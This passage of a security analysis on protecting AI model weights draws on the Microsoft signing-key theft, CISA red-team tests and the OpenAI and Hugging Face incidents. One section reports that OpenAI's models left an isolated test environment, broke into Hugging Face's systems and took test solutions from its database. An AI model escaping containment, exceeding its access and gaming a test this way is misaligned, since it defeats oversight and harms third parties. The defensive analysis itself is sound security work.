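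The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, gives the fullest public account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The intruders, whom the board links to China, entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

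The key should not have worked. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open business and government accounts as well. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

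Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and when the panel finished its review in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

Many accounts nevertheless say that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. They follow Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023). In that version, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and the key ended up in the dump by mistake. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft called this the most probable route but had no logs showing the theft, because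 it had not kept them long enough.

Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public explanation until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft still gave as its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors let key material leave the secure environment, and that the hackers reached it through the engineer's account. But the Board reports that Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump no more probable than other explanations.

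We therefore can't learn much from the case about any particular route, but it is good evidence that a careful company can lose a small secret and be unable to find out how. Microsoft said it kept its production systems highly isolated, with background checks, dedicated accounts, hardware login tokens and no email.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft in June 2023, when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. It used an alert its staff had written and detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive licence.

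### Keys that decrypt the weights

Encrypted weights depend on a secret even smaller than Microsoft's. A common type of encryption key has 256 bits, which a person can write on paper as 64 characters. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup disk, the thief needs only the key from the enclave, and the outbound limit will not stop it from leaving.

The theft of encrypted model weights and their decryption key would be harder to contain than the theft of Microsoft's signing key. The hackers had to present their forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, where the State Department could see the results in its logs and Microsoft could stop accepting the key. Someone who has both the encrypted weights and the matching key never needs to connect to the owner's systems again.

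The best protection is to make the key impossible to copy. A hardware security module is a device that uses a key on request without revealing it. If the key cannot leave the module, and the module decrypts only for machines inside the enclave, a thief has to move 2 TB of decrypted weights through the capped exit. In practice, a module usually unlocks a second key that does most of the decryption, so that key must be protected too. The secure key storage that the draft SL5 standard requires on AI chips would protect it, as long as the module releases it only to chips that have proved their identity.

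The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated key storage too, along with several practices that carry over to weights with some changes:

- **Narrow scope.** One Microsoft key could open almost any mailbox in the affected service. An AI company should encrypt each checkpoint and each backup with a different key, so that a stolen key opens only one copy.
- **Frequent replacement.** The panel suggests replacing keys automatically, for example every month. This works well for signing keys, because servers can refuse the old ones. An old encrypted disk still opens with its old key, so the company also has to destroy the disk or encrypt its contents again.
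- **Long records.** The panel wants cloud companies to log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. An enclave has few legitimate reasons to decrypt the weights, mostly starting or restarting a job, so staff can check each use against a list of jobs.

Like keys, a model's architecture and the research code behind it may be small enough to send out quickly. They may fit into a few megabytes, and each megabyte would take about 80 seconds to send at 100 kbit/s. A company that relies on a cap on outbound data to protect its weights needs other defences for this information, mainly tight control over who can read it.

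### Copies outside the enclave

A limit on outbound data protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and has no effect on a usable copy that an outsider already holds. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Stray copies of a model can build up inside a company without any attacker. If an enclave is newer than the model it holds, earlier checkpoints may still be on ordinary storage. Researchers may have made a reduced version to test on a smaller machine. A failed disk may go back to its manufacturer with readable data on it. Crash dumps need particular care because a server running a model may save part of the weights, or the key to them, when it fails. Microsoft's explanation remains unproven, but it is easy to imagine a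 file leaving an AI company's protected segment for debugging without anyone realising what is in it.

The company can start its search with the records of every job and account that has read the full weights, then check where each one saved its output. Scanning office and cloud storage for very large files would find some of the remaining copies. Automatic scans may miss others. Microsoft admitted that its tools for finding exposed credentials had limitations, and a scan for large files may miss a model that someone has split into many smaller ones.

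Setting up a cap may also help with the search. Anthropic reported that its outbound controls had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems. A team that has to justify a nightly 300 GB transfer will find out what it contains, and some such transfers may be copies of a model that nobody had listed.

Deleting the copies that the search finds is only a partial remedy, because nobody can prove that no others exist. It is safer for the enclave to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to disk and to keep the keys in its own hardware, so that any copy later forgotten on an office server is unreadable. Crash dumps should stay inside the enclave, where engineers can examine them, and broken disks should be shredded, not returned to the supplier.

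## Whether these lessons apply to AI research networks

It is reasonable to doubt that the five intrusions reveal much about AI research networks. They are famous because they went badly, most of the victims had poor defences, and the shop tills in the 2013 retail breach have little in common with racks of AI chips. Security tests and more recent intrusions at AI companies give some idea of how far these doubts are justified.

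### The missing denominator

Nobody can work out from five famous breaches how often protected segments fail, because failures don't make the news when the attackers find nothing of interest or nobody notices. Suppose attackers get into the office networks of 1,000 companies that have such a segment, and five of these intrusions end in a disaster that makes the news. If the other 995 segments held, the failure rate is 0.5 percent. If 600 of them also failed without making the news, the rate is about 60 percent.

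Most weak boundaries probably never lead to a reported intrusion. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched an infrastructure organisation's network for intruders, at its invitation, and found no sign of any. They did find poor separation between IT and OT, carelessly stored credentials, and administrator accounts that worked on many workstations. An attacker could have done a lot with these weaknesses, though none is known to have done so. The organisation's logging was also inadequate, so an earlier intruder might have left no trace.

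The best-known intrusions also tend to be those that caused visible harm. People notice a blackout or an idle port, but the SolarWinds attackers read email for months before anyone knew. Thefts of model weights can be just as hard to notice, so they probably happen more often than the public record shows. RAND faced this problem when it listed ways to steal weights. It included a few advanced methods because several experts testified that states had used them, although the evidence was not public.

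Famous intrusions show what is possible, even though they are not a representative sample. The SolarWinds compromise alone proves that a correctly signed update can carry a backdoor. A company can therefore use these cases to decide what to check, but it needs other evidence to judge how likely each failure is.

### What red teams reached

Red teams are testers who imitate real attackers and record what they do. Their reports can therefore trace the route from the first foothold to the last server, a record that is missing for Target. CISA has published detailed results for at least five organisations since 2023. Four had asked for the test, and the fifth, a federal agency, got no warning. The two latest tests, published together in August 2026, were at a government services organisation and a water utility, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the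 Microscope* (2026).

| Organisation | What the team reached | What stopped or slowed it | What defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Directory service; workstations next to the most sensitive systems | A second login factor; lack of time | Nothing during the intrusion |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Directory service; high-value systems; a partner organisation | Lack of a Windows login, for a while | Nothing during the intrusion |
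| Infrastructure operator, published in 2024 | Directory service; several sensitive systems | Defenders who cut its access; no path to the OT devices | Much of its activity on Linux, little on Windows |
| Government services organisation, published in 2026 | Directory service; sensitive systems; cloud accounts | Nothing that prevented full control | Alerts, but not the intrusion |
| Water utility, published in 2026 | Directory service; sensitive systems; cloud accounts | Defenders who isolated its first footholds | The first entry and part of what followed |

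The testers took control of the directory service at all five organisations. This may be typical, since CISA's 2024 advisory *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* says that gaining access to Active Directory is not unusual in most of the agency's tests. But five is a very small sample. Even if CISA had picked the organisations at random, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate of about 55 percent, which would produce that result one time in 20. The selection was not random, either. Organisations that ask for a test may be more careful or more worried than others, and CISA has reason to publish the most instructive tests.

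The most sensitive systems sometimes resisted intrusion better than the directories did. In 2022, CISA's team failed to reach either of its two assigned servers. A prompt for a second login factor stopped it at one. To reach the other, the team planned to use a connection that an administrator had already opened and that would accept further sessions without another login. It ran out of time, though CISA considered the plan viable. The second factor protected the server during the test, but a patient intruder might have found a way around it, as the Ukrainian dispatchers' attackers could have.

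The test published in 2024 offers the best evidence that an inner segment can stay secure after intruders compromise the directory. CISA's team altered data from physical equipment and logged in to a screen showing the equipment's status, but it never found a route to the network that held the equipment. The testers also kept malware on administrators' workstations for several weeks, hoping that somebody would carry one into a more sensitive network. As far as they could tell, this did not work.

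Shared accounts mattered as much as they did at Maersk. At one site of the operator that CISA tested in 2022, only domain controllers could communicate between the public and private parts of the network, so the testers went through them. At the federal agency, by contrast, the testers took over an entire group of servers running Solaris, an older operating system, but then got stuck because those servers did not use a central directory and the team had no login for the Windows network. CISA thought a determined attacker could probably have continued by guessing weak passwords. Its own team got in with a phishing email instead, and found a file of administrator passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder. Two of the accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years.

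After that, nothing protected the agency's most important servers. CISA saw no noticeable extra restrictions on any of those its team reached.

### Small transfers that nobody stopped

The red teams also tried to send data out, though never anything as large as a leading model. In 2022, the testers sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside machine, and the operator reported no reaction. At the federal agency, a fault in the testers' software produced 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, which the agency's tools did not flag as unusual. At that rate, a thief would need 250 afternoons to copy a 2 TB model.

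The organisation in the 2024 advisory probably blocked a 1 GB transfer, but the team then successfully sent the same amount in 100 MB blocks. Defenders cut off the machine some hours later. Sending a 2 TB model this way would take 20,000 blocks, or about two weeks at one block a minute. Limiting the size of each transfer is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the total amount transferred.

### Better defenders and unrealistic tests

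Poor defences explain a lot of the older cases. Target had easy-to-guess passwords, and Maersk still had servers running Windows 2000. An AI company might reply that it fixed such problems long ago.

Some of the organisations in the tests could have said the same. CISA credited the operator it tested in 2022 with "a mature cyber posture", yet nobody there noticed the three-month intrusion. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that security staff at the government services organisation received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Target's security team had made much the same mistake 13 years before the advisory appeared.

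The water utility is a more encouraging example. Its staff quarantined the first infected machines within minutes. The testers then switched to an assumed breach, in which the test continues as if an attacker already had a foothold, and the utility intercepted some of the later activity too (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The testers eventually controlled the directory, but a real attacker would have had to start again after the first failure, against alerted defenders. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA attributed the contrast between the two organisations to their procedures and use of technology.

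Other features of the tests make defenders look worse than they are. In the 2024 advisory, the defenders spent weeks removing the testers, until only four footholds remained. The organisation then told them to stand down so that the test could continue. But some features make defenders look better. CISA's teams had months where a state might take years, and they reported the flaw they had used to enter soon after using it. The defenders in the 2024 test found much of the activity only because of that warning. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

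The tests only partly answer the objection about old defences. They show that a capable attacker could still take control of a company's directory in the 2020s, even at organisations that took security seriously. But a well-funded AI developer may be much better defended than a water utility, so an equally detailed published test of such a developer would be more informative here than all five of CISA's tests.

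### Criminals and states

RAND classifies attackers' operations by the people, time and money behind them. An operation by a cybercrime syndicate is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state institution is equivalent to 100 people with varied skills working for a year with up to $10 million. The classes mark thresholds on a continuum, so some attacks fall between them. The table places each case only roughly because the attackers' budgets are not public.

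| Case | Attackers | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Criminals | Cybercrime syndicate, or one class lower |
| Ukrainian grid | Russian state group | Standard state operation |
| NotPetya at Maersk | Russian state group | Standard state operation, but not one aimed at Maersk |
| SolarWinds | Russian intelligence service | Standard state operation, possibly higher |
| Colonial Pipeline | Criminals | Cybercrime syndicate |

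A measure that would have stopped Target's thieves may not stop a state, partly because the thieves had alternatives. If Target had required a second login factor from every supplier, the thieves could have looked for another retailer. They probably had stolen passwords from many firms, and card numbers from one shop are about as good as those from another. A state that wants the weights of one particular model has no such alternative. It might steal a logged-in user's session, buy an undisclosed flaw in the VPN device, recruit an employee, or spend a year getting into a supplier. Many ordinary security measures work by making a company a less attractive target than others, so they do little against an attacker who wants something only that company has.

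If ten criminals can cross a boundary, a state almost certainly can too, so the weaknesses at Target and Colonial matter for every class of attacker. But keeping criminals out, or holding for three months against a red team, is little evidence that a boundary would stop a state with several years to attack it.

But states do not always use expensive methods. The attackers in Ukraine began with email attachments, and those behind SolarWinds sometimes guessed passwords. Basic measures would have forced them to spend more, wait longer or take greater risks, which could matter for an operation with a limited budget. It is unclear how much. RAND's ratings of what each class of attacker can do are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack methods.

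### Clusters compared with tills and substations

The attackers reached different equipment in each case, but much of their route ran through ordinary office technology. AI companies also have email, suppliers, remote access and a directory service. The comparison is weakest for what is inside the protected segment.

Most AI clusters run Linux, while the attackers in the five cases mainly moved through Windows machines. The 2024 test suggests that running Linux alone offers little protection. CISA's team entered through a Linux web server and found shared storage that held the home folders of hundreds of users. The team collected 61 private login keys from these folders, including keys for two accounts with full control over hundreds of servers. It then gained access to six sensitive systems through a management server. Research clusters often have similar shared storage, because a researcher's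 files must be available on whichever machine runs the job.

An AI research network is harder to protect than a set of tills because more people need access to it. Hardly anyone in Target's offices needed to log in to a till, whereas an AI company's cluster exists for its researchers to use. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one percent chance per year of losing control of an account or session. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then 18 percent with 20 people and 95 percent with 300. These figures are only illustrative. The risks are not really independent, because one phishing campaign can catch several people. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require its full weights, which suggests that much of this access is for convenience.

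Frequent code changes make intruders harder to spot. Almost any new program on a substation computer is suspicious, but a research cluster may run hundreds of new programs a day, many of them at night. In the 2024 test, defenders noticed a stolen key because its sessions had unusual start times and lengths. The same check would produce many false alarms among researchers who start a job at 2 a.m. and leave it running for a week. Security staff would do better to monitor patterns that should stay the same even when the research changes, such as which programs open the weight files and which outside addresses the servers contact.

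Firewalls can separate the tills in different shops, but they are impractical between machines in a training cluster because the chips exchange so much data during training. It is safer to assume that an intruder who controls one machine in the cluster can reach the others, and to treat the whole cluster as a single compartment. The lesson of Maersk then applies to the cluster's outer boundary, including the accounts that work on both sides of it.

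The size of the weights favours the defender if the company caps its outbound traffic. Colonial's attackers copied about 100 GB and Target's thieves 11 GB, so a 2 TB model is about 20 times the size of the larger theft. None of the five cases shows a thief taking that much data or a defender preventing such a theft.

AI agents with their own accounts have no close equivalent in the older cases. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with little supervision, and it may need permission to start jobs, read files or change code. It cannot touch a physical security key, so the usual second login factor does not suit it. A company can instead limit where and under what conditions a program's account may log in. Neither organisation in CISA's 2026 advisory had such rules in its cloud directory, and CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use them, according to Expert Insights' *CISA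 Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). AI companies may be better prepared than CISA's clients because they have more agents. If they are not, an intruder who steals an agent's credentials gets an account that works at any hour and has no human user who might notice unusual activity.

### OpenAI's internal forum in 2023

There is little public evidence from AI companies themselves, but it includes an intrusion that apparently did not reach the most valuable systems. In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but reportedly did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

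This is weak evidence that a boundary between office systems and model systems can work, because no public account says whether the hacker tried to go further. OpenAI's executives reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, which would put the attack near the bottom of RAND's scale. Employees' discussions may also contain know-how that a rival could use without any weights, so the theft was not harmless.

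OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, reportedly because no customer or partner information had been stolen. The public learned of it from a journalist more than a year later, so other AI companies may have had similar intrusions that nobody has reported.

### Hugging Face in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets, disclosed a much deeper intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset, which gave the intruder control of a machine that processes datasets. The intruder then took over the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and computing clusters, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend.

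The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it checked its published software and found it clean. It was still determining whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. The intruder could also have copied files without tampering with them. Copying would matter for private models, but hardly for public ones, which anyone may download.

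OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that the intruders were its own models, which had left an isolated test environment. The models took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts of how the models got into Hugging Face differed significantly. Some early details may therefore need correction.

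Much of the Hugging Face intrusion resembled those at Target and Maersk. The intruder found credentials on one machine and used them to reach others. This is the most direct evidence that lateral movement works in AI infrastructure as it does elsewhere. The entry point was more specific to the industry, because AI companies have to accept and process large amounts of data from strangers. That supports keeping the systems that handle incoming data well separated from those that hold weights. But Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention a weight enclave, so the incident did not test one.

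The campaign's speed was new. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from roughly four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That averages one action every 22 seconds, so an hour's delay in answering an alarm would allow about 160 more. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

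AI helped the defenders too. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the record of the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. An AI company could avoid this problem by choosing and testing a model for investigations before it needs one.

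RAND's classes depend partly on how many skilled people are behind an operation, so cheap automated attackers also make them harder to apply. Hugging Face expects AI agents to lower the cost of broad and patient attacks. If so, a small criminal group may soon be able to run operations that once required a state's staff, though AI agents would not give it the physical access or recruited insiders that a state can also use. Tighter boundaries can slow research, and OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter infrastructure controls it introduced while fixing the flaws did so.

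### Leaked weights without a known break-in

No AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that someone broke into its network and copied the weights of a leading model. In the leaks that RAND counted, the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately, so no boundary around the developer's own servers would have helped. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the company's model.

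The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only mildly reassuring. A company that discovered one might keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. Another company might never discover the theft, because a thief who ran the stolen weights on private computers would leave no trace like the forged logins that exposed the theft of Microsoft's signing key.
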